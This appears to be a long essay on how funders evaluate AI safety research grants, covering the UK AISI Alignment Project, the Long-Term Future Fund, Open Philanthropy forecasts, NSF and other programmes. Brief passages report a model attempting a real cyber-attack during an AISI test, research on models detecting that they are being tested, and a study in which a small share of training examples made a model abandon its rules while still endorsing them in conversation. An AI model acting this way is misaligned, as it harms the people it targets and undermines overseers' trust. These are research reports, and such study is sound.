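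The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports winners in eight countries. Some come from fields with little connection to AI safety. For example, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT will apply the theory of incentives to the rules around AI systems. Awards like theirs are a good test of whether a funding call can bring new people to a problem.

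### What grantees have to report

AISI pays grantees monthly in arrears, provided they report progress against milestones, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. AISI sets the level of monitoring case by case. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes the typical arrangement as a monthly call with a "research sponsor", the expert AISI assigned to the project, plus agreed metrics, including financial ones. When the project ends, the team submits a final evaluation report on its findings, deliverables and overall impact. Alignment Project staff then check whether the team achieved what it agreed to do.

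Under these rules, AISI will know whether researchers did the work and what they produced. It will learn much less about whether anyone noticed or used the results, because the final report is due before most outsiders have had time to try them. At that point, grantees can do little more than predict their project's impact. Short follow-up forms after one and two years would collect the missing information with little extra work, but the guidance does not mention any.

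AISI does not appear to have published any of the final reports or a plan for evaluating the programme as a whole. It may have an internal plan, since it wrote its public documents mainly for applicants. Applicants had to outline how their findings would reach people who could apply them, and shortlisted teams worked on their theory of change with AISI. An evaluator could compare those forecasts with what happened.

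AISI asked less about what applicants would do without the money. According to AISI's *Grants*, an earlier scheme, the Challenge Fund, sought research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". The Alignment Project's five criteria (relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and capacity) include no such test. The nearest thing is a budget statement of up to 200 words, in which applicants explained why they needed financial help. AISI could still ask all 101 shortlisted teams the question, although the winners' answers would be less reliable now that they have the money.

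### Following all 101 teams

AISI could publish its measures and follow-up dates now, which would stop it from later choosing whichever measure made the programme look best. One possible schedule starts from the announcement of the awards:

| Date | What to record for all 101 teams |
|---|---|
| February 2027 | Whether the project went ahead, who paid, and how much smaller or later it was than planned |
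| February 2028 | Everything the team has published since applying, and how much of it addresses the problem in the proposal |
| February 2029 | Who has used the results, and which team members still work on the problem |

Tracing the teams should be fairly easy. The application form asked for a link to the lead applicant's research or career profile and for the team's five most relevant earlier outputs, so an evaluator could also see what people were doing before the call. But the applicants gave AISI and its funding partners permission to process their data, so an outside evaluator might need a separate agreement.

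AISI should also keep every score, including those from its partners. Each funder could assess applications by its own criteria, so there may be no single cutoff score for funding. Canadian money paid for four Canadian researchers' projects, two of which are described by Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute. A Canadian proposal may therefore have been funded when an equally good one from elsewhere was rejected. An evaluator who did not know which funders had considered which proposals could wrongly conclude that the rejected proposal had been judged weaker, when it was only ineligible for Canadian money.

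The same records could identify the marginal grants. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its £5.6 million did not influence the selection process but let the programme fund more projects that reviewers had already vetted. At the average award, that would pay for about 12 projects. If AISI noted which projects it would have dropped without the money, it could publish how they compared with the rest. Open Philanthropy never published such a comparison for its eight marginal projects from 2015.

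### How large an effect could the study detect?

Suppose the main measure is whether the team's leader is still working on alignment in February 2028, and that half of the leaders of unfunded teams are. The standard error describes how far the observed difference between the two groups is likely to stray from the true difference by chance:

standard error = √[0.5 × 0.5 × (1/60 + 1/41)] ≈ 0.10, or 10 percentage points

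Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means about 20 percentage points. But if the true effect were exactly 20 points, the observed difference would fall below that threshold about half the time. For the study to detect it four times out of five, the true effect would have to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 28 points. The grants would have to raise the share still working on alignment from 50% to 78%.

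Few grants are likely to do that. Even the Dutch award that Bol and colleagues studied raised the share of full professors by nine percentage points, and a study of the Alignment Project could easily miss an effect of that size. If it found a difference of ten points, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from minus 10 to plus 30, so AISI would be wrong to report that the grants had achieved nothing.

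Smaller calls have a harder time, as these figures for the same 50% base rate show:

| Funded and unfunded teams | Standard error | Difference the study would reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| 392 and 392 | 4 points | 10 points |
| 60 and 41 | 10 points | 28 points |
| 37 and 37 | 12 points | 33 points |
| 20 and 20 | 16 points | 44 points |
| 10 and 10 | 22 points | None, because even a rise to 100% is only 50 points |

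A funder with 20 grants and 20 near-misses should not rely on this test alone. It could pool its results with those of other funders if they all used the same measures. Eight rounds the size of the Alignment Project would be enough to detect a ten-point effect. The funder could also ask the near-misses what happened to their projects. If eight out of ten did the same project with someone else's money, that would be informative even without a significance test.

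Expanding the comparison group for the 60 winners to include all 740 or so unfunded applicants would lower the smallest detectable difference from 28 points to 19. However, most of the added applicants failed at the first stage and would be a poor match for the winners.

The choice of measure matters more. Nearly all the funded projects should go ahead, so the comparison depends on how many of the unfunded ones do. If 95% of the funded projects went ahead, the study would reliably detect a difference as long as no more than about 75% of the unfunded ones did. Uptake by developers is much harder to study because it is rare. If developers used results from 10% of the unfunded teams, the grants would have to raise that share to about a third for the study to reliably detect the effect.

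Information from before the call can also make the comparison more precise. Suppose the measure is the share of a team's papers that are about alignment, and the team's earlier record explains half of the variation in that share. Adjusting for that record would then improve precision about as much as doubling the number of teams.

### Coaching, and money from elsewhere

All the shortlisted teams had about three or four weeks before the final decision to improve their proposals with an AISI research sponsor, who helped with methods, plans and budgets. If this coaching made the losing projects better, comparing winners with losers would leave out its benefit.

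Suppose 30% of these projects would have produced a useful result with neither coaching nor a grant, 50% with coaching alone and 70% with both. The comparison would show a 20-point effect, which is correct for the grant but only half of the programme's 40-point effect. To estimate the effect of coaching, AISI would also have to follow teams that narrowly missed the shortlist and so received no coaching.

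Some of the 41 unsuccessful teams have probably found other funding, because experts had helped improve their proposals and safety funding was growing quickly. As in the NIH studies, replacement money narrows the gap between winners and losers. AISI also let winners take money from other sources if they declared it. The evaluator therefore needs a full record of who paid for what in both groups, since the study might otherwise compare teams with two funders to teams with one.

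Besides money, the winners could get computing resources and regular advice from AISI, and the study could not easily separate the effects of each. The advice also complicates the measurement of uptake, because a sponsor who has followed a project for two years may introduce its methods into AISI's own work. That would be real uptake, and perhaps one of the programme's main benefits, but an evaluator should report it separately from uptake by organisations that had no part in the grant.

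### After the organisers leave

In February 2026, AISI and the UK government expected a second round to open that summer. The programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, now tells applicants, without giving a reason, that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026 but that AISI expects to run further academic grant schemes.

Some of the people behind the first round have also left. Irving (2026) explained in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons and would start a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area. The nonprofit became Resolution, which Timaeus merged into. Its founders include Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from AISI's Alignment Team, which ran the Alignment Project, and Resolution expected more of the team's researchers to join. In August AISI appointed a new director and a new chief strategy officer (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top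 team*, 2026).

AISI may still evaluate the grants. Its grantees still have to submit their reports, and Irving planned to stay on as an adviser. It also still works on alignment. In October, AISI (2026) published an investigation into why a model had attempted a real cyber-attack during one of its tests.

AISI should still have the proposals, scores and progress reports, but these won't contain everything the departing staff knew. A research sponsor may remember that a team set easy milestones because its main idea was so risky, or that one of the 41 losing proposals was better than several winners. A successor who sees only a middling score for feasibility would have to guess why it was given. AISI could ask the sponsors, including those who have left, to write a page on each shortlisted project, covering the best result they had hoped for and their main doubt. That would take a few days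 in 2026. By 2029 the sponsors will have forgotten much of this, and they will know which projects succeeded, which tends to change what people remember expecting.

The former staff would be well informed but poorly placed to make the final assessment, because they would be judging their own choices, as Open Philanthropy's staff did in 2017. They also now work alongside some of the people they would be assessing. An early paper from a funded team has six authors, one of whom is at Resolution.

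The programme's advisory board could supply other experts, but it includes Yoshua Bengio, whose nonprofit LawZero won one of the grants. AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest when selecting projects, and an evaluation would need the same rule. An outside evaluator with access to AISI's files could interview the former sponsors and leave the ratings to people with no stake in the projects.

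### Results in a fast-moving field

AISI had planned to notify winners by 19 November 2025, and it announced the awards three months after that date. It recommended that projects last between six months and two years (four to six months if AISI funded them directly). Amii's two projects have $165,000 each for one year, with an option to extend for another. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, has two years of funding for five full-time researchers. Many final reports will therefore arrive in 2027 and early 2028, and good evidence of uptake may take another year or more.

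That may be too slow. When the programme began, Irving said that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development", as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported. Resolution's founders think that AI far more capable than people may arrive within a few years. They worry that the field will have very few chances to build on ideas if separate organisations exchange them only every six months. Three years would allow six exchanges, and a two-year project that published nothing until the end would miss most of them.

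If they are right, an evaluation in 2029 will come too late to influence the grants that matter most. The February 2027 check would be more useful, even though it could show only which projects depended on the money. If progress is slower, the later checks will still help AISI choose projects and people. AISI does not have to decide who is right before it starts, because the first step is the same either way.

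Some results will go out of date sooner than others. The ELLIS team is studying how models detect that someone is testing them, and plans to release benchmarks and methods for examining and changing this behaviour. Newer models may behave differently, so parts of this work could become outdated as quickly as Cybench did. At Stanford, Benjamin Van Roy is developing a general mathematical theory of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. A good theory should outlast any one model, but it will take longer to judge because someone has to check whether its assumptions hold for real systems.

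AI could also do the same work as the theoretical projects, and do it faster. Models can already settle open problems in mathematics, and a proof that takes a team until 2028 may by then take a model a few days. The grant would then only have made the result arrive sooner. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, so an evaluator should check both whether a project's theorems are correct and whether other researchers have adopted its definitions.

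At least one funded team has already published a paper. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested a way of shaping a model's motives by training it on documents about how it should behave, before the usual training on examples. They invented a task in which a model sends out trading ships and can either follow a charter of rules or maximise profit. They trained one model on a large set of documents about systems that follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

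The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter. After this change, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. Baines and colleagues concluded that public evidence does not yet show the technique can solve the main difficulties of aligning powerful AI.

The paper appeared in September 2026, seven months after AISI announced the awards, so some outputs arrive quickly. Four of the five earlier studies it cites as evidence that the technique can work are from 2026, after the deadline for full applications, so the team can't have planned around them when it applied. If AISI checks its grantees strictly against the outcomes they agreed at the start, it may penalise teams for responding to new research, something it should encourage. A better rule would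 let teams change their milestones, as long as they recorded the date and the reason before they knew the results.

The paper acknowledges both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, so the credit is already shared. AISI's record of declared co-funding should show how much each contributed, but not what the team would have done with only one funder.

The usual measure of uptake, the number of methods developers have adopted, would also miss much of the paper's possible benefit, because the paper mainly warns against relying too heavily on an existing method. Its value depends on whether developers who use that method come to trust it less or test it more carefully. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all helped to fund the Alignment Project, so AISI is in a good position to ask them.

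## What funders publish about past grants, and why it is so little

AISI requires a final report from every Alignment Project grantee, so it will eventually have a private report on each of its 60 projects. Other funders also keep private records. The Long-Term Future Fund's grantees send it progress reports every six months, and Coefficient Giving's staff write an internal case for each grant. Outsiders see only what funders choose to publish, and the amount varies widely across five programmes. In the table, "none found" means that the programme's announcements and grant records contain nothing of the kind, though it may exist elsewhere.

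| Programme | List of grants | Reasons for each | Grantee reports | Funder's own review | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Yes, with amounts | Usually a few sentences | None found | One call (2017); staff forecasts (2022) | None found |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Yes, with some exceptions | Long for some grants | Private | Commissioned, but disappointing | Ratings (2021); review of process (2023) |
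| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Yes, with amounts | Summary of each project | None found | None found | None found |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | Yes, without individual amounts | Project titles only | None found | None found | None found |

Coefficient Giving's public entries are useful for tracing money but give few reasons for the grants. Open Philanthropy explained a $5 million grant to the NSF programme in two sentences. Good Ventures' *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research* records $1 million over two years from January 2024 for a study of whether language models form internal representations of themselves and their users. A reader can compare that plan with the team's later papers, but the entry doesn't indicate what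 result would have justified the grant or what worried the staff who recommended it.

### Grants that outlived their sponsor

OpenAI's call has the thinnest record of the five. In 2023, *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million, in partnership with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, for research on the safety of AI systems much smarter than people. Laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could get a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and research.

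OpenAI particularly wanted people who had never worked on alignment. An evaluator could check whether the programme brought such people into the field by counting how many winners were new to alignment and how many still work on it, but a web search turns up no list of winners. At the advertised grant sizes, $10 million could have funded between five and 100 grants, so ten good papers from the programme could mean two per grant or one for every ten grants.

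Acknowledgements in papers help only a little. Searches for papers that mention a Superalignment grant found one, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024). One author thanks OpenAI for the grant and Stanford for other support, and co-authors thank nine more funders. The thanks are for supporting the author, so the grant may have paid mainly for other work. Other papers very probably exist, because full-text searches miss many acknowledgements. Searching this way therefore gives only a minimum count of papers, and it misses anyone who used the money to learn the field.

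OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, which was behind the call, before any one-year fellowship could have finished. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), OpenAI announced the team in mid-2023, promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years, and dissolved it in May 2024, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. OpenAI disbanded a successor team in February 2026. Other employees may have followed the grants, but the people who chose the research topics were no longer there to say which results they had hoped for.

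OpenAI has since started another fellowship for outside researchers, running from September 2026 to February 2027. It expects each fellow to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset. If OpenAI publishes the fellows' names, anyone can check whether each fellow produced one.

The AI Safety Fund also changed managers in 2025, when the Meridian Institute announced that it was closing and the Frontier Model Forum, which owns the fund, took over. The Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fund has raised over $10 million from those companies and several philanthropic donors. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who share more than $5 million.

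Two of the 11, FutureHouse and the University of Illinois, had also won grants in Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for benchmarks. Their new projects, on benchmarks for scientific experiments and for hacking by AI agents, are similar to their earlier ones. If either group publishes another test, an outsider would need the dates and budgets of both grants to work out who paid for it, and the Forum's announcement has neither. An outside review would be particularly valuable for this fund because the companies that fund it also build the kind of models that several grantees are testing.

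### What the NSF records show

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years for research on systems that include machine learning, such as robots and medical software. Unusually, NSF defined success in advance. The programme would succeed if developers of future systems could explain in ordinary language why a system was safe to use in unpredictable conditions and support the explanation with rigorous evidence.

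An evaluator could test this by asking developers for both. But NSF did not set a date or say how many developers would have to pass. Developers might also pass because of research NSF had not funded. The call was stricter about relabelling, excluding projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better ordinary performance. That should have kept out some researchers with no interest in safety.

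NSF announced the first 11 projects, with $10.9 million in funding, in October 2023 and published a short summary of each. Two of them concern generative AI, one at Harvard and one shared by UCLA and Illinois. Most of the others deal with robots, vehicles or other autonomous systems, and one with power grids. NSF may have wanted this mix, but Open Philanthropy made its $5 million grant under its programme on risks from advanced AI, so it would need to judge separately how much of the work bears on those risks.

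Records of individual awards list amounts, dates and plans but no results. The record for the University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* lists $1,499,417 from August 2024. The one for Arizona State University's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems* lists $750,000 for four years, ending in September 2027. Only projects with total budgets above $800,000 could run for four years, and the university has two partners, so $750,000 is probably only its share. An evaluator who treated it as the whole project's budget would underestimate the cost of the research.

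The abstracts are less informative than they look. CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, a copy of a second-round award record, describes work at Georgia Tech that runs until September 2027. Much of its abstract closely follows the wording of the NSF call. For example, the complaint that traditional systems are "evaluated pointwise with respect to a fixed test set" appears in both. Researchers naturally echo a call when they apply to it, and the full proposal presumably had far more detail. But a reader of the public record learns mainly that the project fits the call, and could not easily tell whether the work is new or has only been relabelled.

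It would be unfair to fault NSF for the missing results yet, because the first three-year projects could not have finished before autumn 2026. In February 2025, the programme's researchers met others in the field at the University of Pennsylvania. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Durrett and colleagues, 2025) draws on their discussions to set out an agenda for future research. Planning that agenda was probably a better use of the day than reviewing grants less than a year and a half old. NSF planned to hold a meeting of grantees every year, and it could conveniently collect results at a later one.

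### A $100,000 video game

The Long-Term Future Fund publishes enough for outsiders to identify its failed grants. In their payout report for January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues counted 327 grants worth $12.16 million. But 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. Even if an outsider could rate all the others, the overall success rate could still fall anywhere within a range of 16 percentage points.

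In 2023, the fund said it planned to evaluate its past grants and hoped to share figures on its training grants within a few months. It also wanted to involve outside groups, though these would probably still come from the effective altruism community, because they would already understand which results mattered to the fund.

The next public news of this plan came in an argument over a grant for a video game. In *Review of Past Grants*, Nicolae (2024) reported finding a $100,000 grant in the fund's database, made in July 2022 to a company called Lone Pine Games. The company was to make and market a game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, Nicolae could find no trace of the game outside the fund's website. Nicolae wrote that many other grants looked worse, including some to independent researchers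 who had published no papers, and called for a thorough review of the fund's first seven years.

A fund manager agreed that the fund should publish more evaluations. The manager wrote that the fund had commissioned some, but had been "unhappy with the results" and was looking for a better approach. The manager thought this should be a priority for the second half of 2024, and offered to compare Nicolae's list of apparent failures with the grantees' private progress reports.

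Oliver Habryka, the main evaluator of the video game grant, accepted that it had turned out badly unless the company still published something, and said he probably wouldn't make it again. But he thought most early-stage projects of this kind end the same way, and pointed out that $100,000 pays for only two to five months of a good software engineer's time at market rates. The fund had also made the grant when money was plentiful and good projects were hard to find.

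Habryka then told donors not to expect the kind of analysis that GiveWell does for global health charities. He argued that nobody can produce it for work on the long-term future, and that anyone who offers to is lying. The effects of health programmes are much easier to observe, and researchers have been refining their methods for far longer. He said donors who insist on that rigour should give to global health, although he expected them to do much less good there.

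He is right that nobody can estimate how many lives a game about AI saves, but Nicolae had asked only whether the game existed, and a few searches had been enough to raise that question. A funder can report which projects finished, which changed direction and which disappeared without estimating their effect on the risk of catastrophe.

The people in this discussion could not trace the next step, from a finished product to its influence. One of them mentioned Universal Paperclips, a game about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. It had over 450,000 players in its first 11 days, but the commenter knew of no lasting effect on AI safety. Another commenter had met several people who discovered safety ideas through the game, and guessed that this was worth more than $100,000. A question about the game in a survey of safety researchers, like the one Bergal's team ran in 2023, would have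 given better evidence than what either commenter happened to know.

### Forecasts about grants

Open Philanthropy has published more about its staff's predictions than about most of its results. Staff who recommend a grant can add forecasts to the internal write-up, each with a probability and a date, and later mark them true or false. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed 2,850 of these forecasts from across the funder's work, which includes causes other than AI, such as farm animal welfare. By March 2022, 1,345 had come due, and staff had marked 743 of those true or false.

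Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Open Philanthropy's staff were reasonably well calibrated, except on events they considered more than 90% likely. Those events happened only slightly more than half the time, though this finding is based on just eight forecasts.

Good calibration alone is easy to achieve. If half of all grantees meet their targets, someone who answers "50%" every time will be perfectly calibrated and completely unhelpful. Prieto therefore also calculated the Brier score, which rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones:

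Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not

A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Open Philanthropy's staff averaged 0.217, modestly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. On resolution, the part of the score that measures how well forecasters separate likely events from unlikely ones, they scored 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. One explanation inside the organisation was that staff made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes.

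The scores may also overstate the staff's accuracy. The person who made a forecast usually marked it, and could decide doubtful cases in their own favor. Staff had not marked another 602 forecasts true or false by the time they came due, often because they were waiting until the grantee asked for more money. A reader suggested that staff might sometimes state 90% confidence to help get a grant approved, which would explain why the 90% forecasts did so badly.

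Even perfect forecasts would not show that the grants did any good. Many of Prieto's examples are about early steps, such as whether a grantee would hire analysts within three months. A funder could predict every hire correctly and still be paying for useless research. Another example gave an 80% chance that the funder would want to renew the grant, so staff were predicting their own opinion. The forecast closest to impact gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would consider the work "very good" after two years. If funders published forecasts like that one after they came due, it would help outsiders judge a grant against what its funder had expected.

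### Reviewing the funder instead of the grants

Donors who cannot assess individual grants can ask someone to assess the funder. In 2023, Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate and recommends where, reviewed two funds that work on global catastrophic risks. These were the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund, which is run by the philanthropic advisers Longview. *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) describes the review of Longview's fund.

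The reviewers read Longview's internal guidance, its list of advisers and the reasoning behind a selection of grants. They judged the process sound and the grants plausibly very cost-effective, but found no clear reason to prefer either fund. Giving What We Can planned to split its own risk fund's budget equally between the two.

Townsend had good reasons for not relying on past results. Longview's fund was new, and many of its grants went to projects that others would have paid for anyway, so a list of successful grantees would have shown little about what the fund had added. The reviewers had only about ten working days for each organisation, including planning and meetings, and saw only one project that Longview had seriously considered and turned down. Townsend also discloses a conflict of interest, which is that Giving What We Can had itself started the Longview fund in 2022.

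A review like this can identify a funder that ignores conflicts of interest or never asks what would happen without its money, but it is much less useful for judging which of two careful funders chooses better. Both may consult experts and weigh the downsides of each grant, yet differ greatly in how often they are right. In an experiment by Baig and colleagues, safety researchers hardly agreed about similar proposals, which suggests that a careful process does not guarantee a good choice.

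### Why funders stay quiet

Cost is the most common explanation for why funders publish so little. In the discussion of the video game, someone proposed spending 2% of a fund's grant money on outside evaluation, or $60,000 for three years of grants at $1 million a year. For the Long-Term Future Fund's 327 grants, 2% would be about $243,000, or $740 per grant. That might buy a day of a reviewer's time for each grant, enough to read the progress reports and send some questions but not to check difficult mathematics. Funding alone would not be enough, because the reviewer would still need answers from busy grantmakers, and the fund had already paid for an evaluation it didn't like. It could at least publish that evaluation with its objections, so that the next evaluator doesn't repeat the same mistakes.

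Publishing ratings can also hurt grantees. Sempere kept most of his private partly because grantees who had produced nothing might already feel bad about it, and a public verdict could lead others to treat them poorly. He thought most of them had taken reasonable risks. His ratings were speculative, and a mistake would do the most harm to the person being rated. He showed the full version to some of the fund's managers, and some of them found it at least somewhat useful.

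These are strong arguments against publishing a stranger's quick verdict on a named student. They are weaker when the verdict is on a company with a $100,000 contract, which is partly why Nicolae chose the video game as the example. They hardly apply to totals, since a funder could report how many training grants led to jobs in the field without naming anyone. A funder could also let organisations reply before it publishes anything about them.

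Some funders, such as the AI Safety Fund with its latest 11 grants, make so few grants that a success rate would mean little, and expect most of them to fail. But a funder with 11 grants can write a paragraph about each, which is more informative than a percentage. The commenter who proposed the 2% budget also wanted funders to label long shots when they make the grants, so that nobody could decide afterwards which grants to count as long shots.

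Candour is harder to protect, because a grantee who knows that a report will be public, or that the next payment depends on it, has good reason to leave out bad news. Staff might also write blander assessments if they expected outsiders to read them. Waiting until after the last payment would help with grantees, although those hoping for another grant will still be careful. For staff, the forecasting study is a good model, because Open Philanthropy published its overall accuracy but kept each person's record private. In its 2017 review of the Future of Life Institute's call, Open Philanthropy was similarly frank about projects, most of which it didn't name.

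The last obstacle is that funders gain little by publishing. Nicolae could criticise the Long-Term Future Fund because it was open about its grants, but nobody could do the same to the Superalignment grants without a list of winners. The Long-Term Future Fund also kept Giving What We Can's recommendation without publishing results. A funder that relies on one large donor has even less reason to persuade the public. Donors could change this by making their money conditional on an evaluation. Co-funders are especially well placed to ask for one, because they have a stake in the programme but didn't necessarily choose the projects.

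### Faster grants, thinner files

There is more reason to review old grants as funders speed up. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an AI safety institute.

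The funder thinks AI may transform the world within a few years, so it has reason to decide quickly. Shorter investigations probably let through more mistakes, and a later review is the main way to find them. But a short investigation may also leave the reviewer with less to work from, since staff who spend two weeks on a grant have less time to write down what they expect from it. Writing a few dated forecasts, including one about the quality of the work, would take minutes and preserve the most important of those expectations.

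Coefficient Giving describes staff time as the main limit on its growth, so every week a grantmaker spends reviewing old grants delays new ones. Outside reviewers could take on much of the work. A tenth of 1% of $1 billion, or $1 million, would pay for 16 reviews at the $60,000 each suggested for the smaller fund.

The funder must also have done some of this thinking already. It recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, more than double what it had given over the previous four years. Staff presumably formed a view of what the earlier money had achieved, and a one-page public version would take little extra time. Publishing only the assessments behind renewals would make grants look more successful than they were, though, because the most disappointing grantees are the least likely to be renewed.

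### Asking the grantees

A much smaller funder has shown that a basic public review can take little work. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has given about $3 million in two rounds of grants to projects ranging from deworming drugs to AI safety. He emailed the grantees a form one year after the second round and three years after the first, then published their answers with his own comments as *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025).

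The 73 entries include failures as well as successes. One neuroscientist found the project harder than expected and returned the money. A grantee who wanted to change how the World Health Organization selects flu strains for vaccines concluded that it wasn't feasible. A team that had set out to speed up the approval of drug trials switched to AI safety after GPT-4 appeared, and two of its members later worked on interpretability at Anthropic. That grant failed by the standard of its original plan, but an evaluator who cared about AI safety might call it a success.

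Through the exercise, Alexander learned that a project he had funded to repeat new psychology experiments had been running for years without his realizing it and had completed 11 of them. He also noticed that when he had liked an idea but couldn't see how it would produce results, his doubt had nearly always been justified.

Alexander points out several weaknesses of self-reports. The lobbying groups impressed him most, but he suspected that lobbyists are better than scientists at sounding successful. He could not follow one team's account of its work on human reproductive cells, and the only evaluator he trusted to understand it had started a competing company. Many grantees had not replied, some because the request went to their spam folders. He received no update on at least two projects and could find no trace of the work.

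His finding that people who wrote good applications tended to do well has a similar problem. The evidence for their success comes largely from their own written updates, so good writers had an advantage at both stages. Someone who had not read the applications would have to check the results independently to find out whether they really did better.

Alexander also tried to value the whole programme. Companies that grew out of the grants were worth about $50 million, and an early investor might have owned 5% of them, or $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants had gone to would-be companies, so if the other four-fifths, which went to charitable projects, did equally well, those grants were "worth" $10 million. He treated this only as a sanity check, and noted that much of the $50 million came from one company. The calculation also assumes that the charitable projects did as well as the companies,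 which is what a donor would want to find out.

Random checks would make self-reports more trustworthy with little extra work. A participant in the video game discussion suggested sending grantees a form that shows their original goals and asks how far they met them, then having a person check some of the answers. If a funder with 73 grants checked 15 at random and found that three grantees had exaggerated, it would estimate that a fifth of all the reports were too favourable, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from one in 20 to two in five. The funder would also need to look up everyone who didn't answer, because checking only the replies would miss projects that had vanished.
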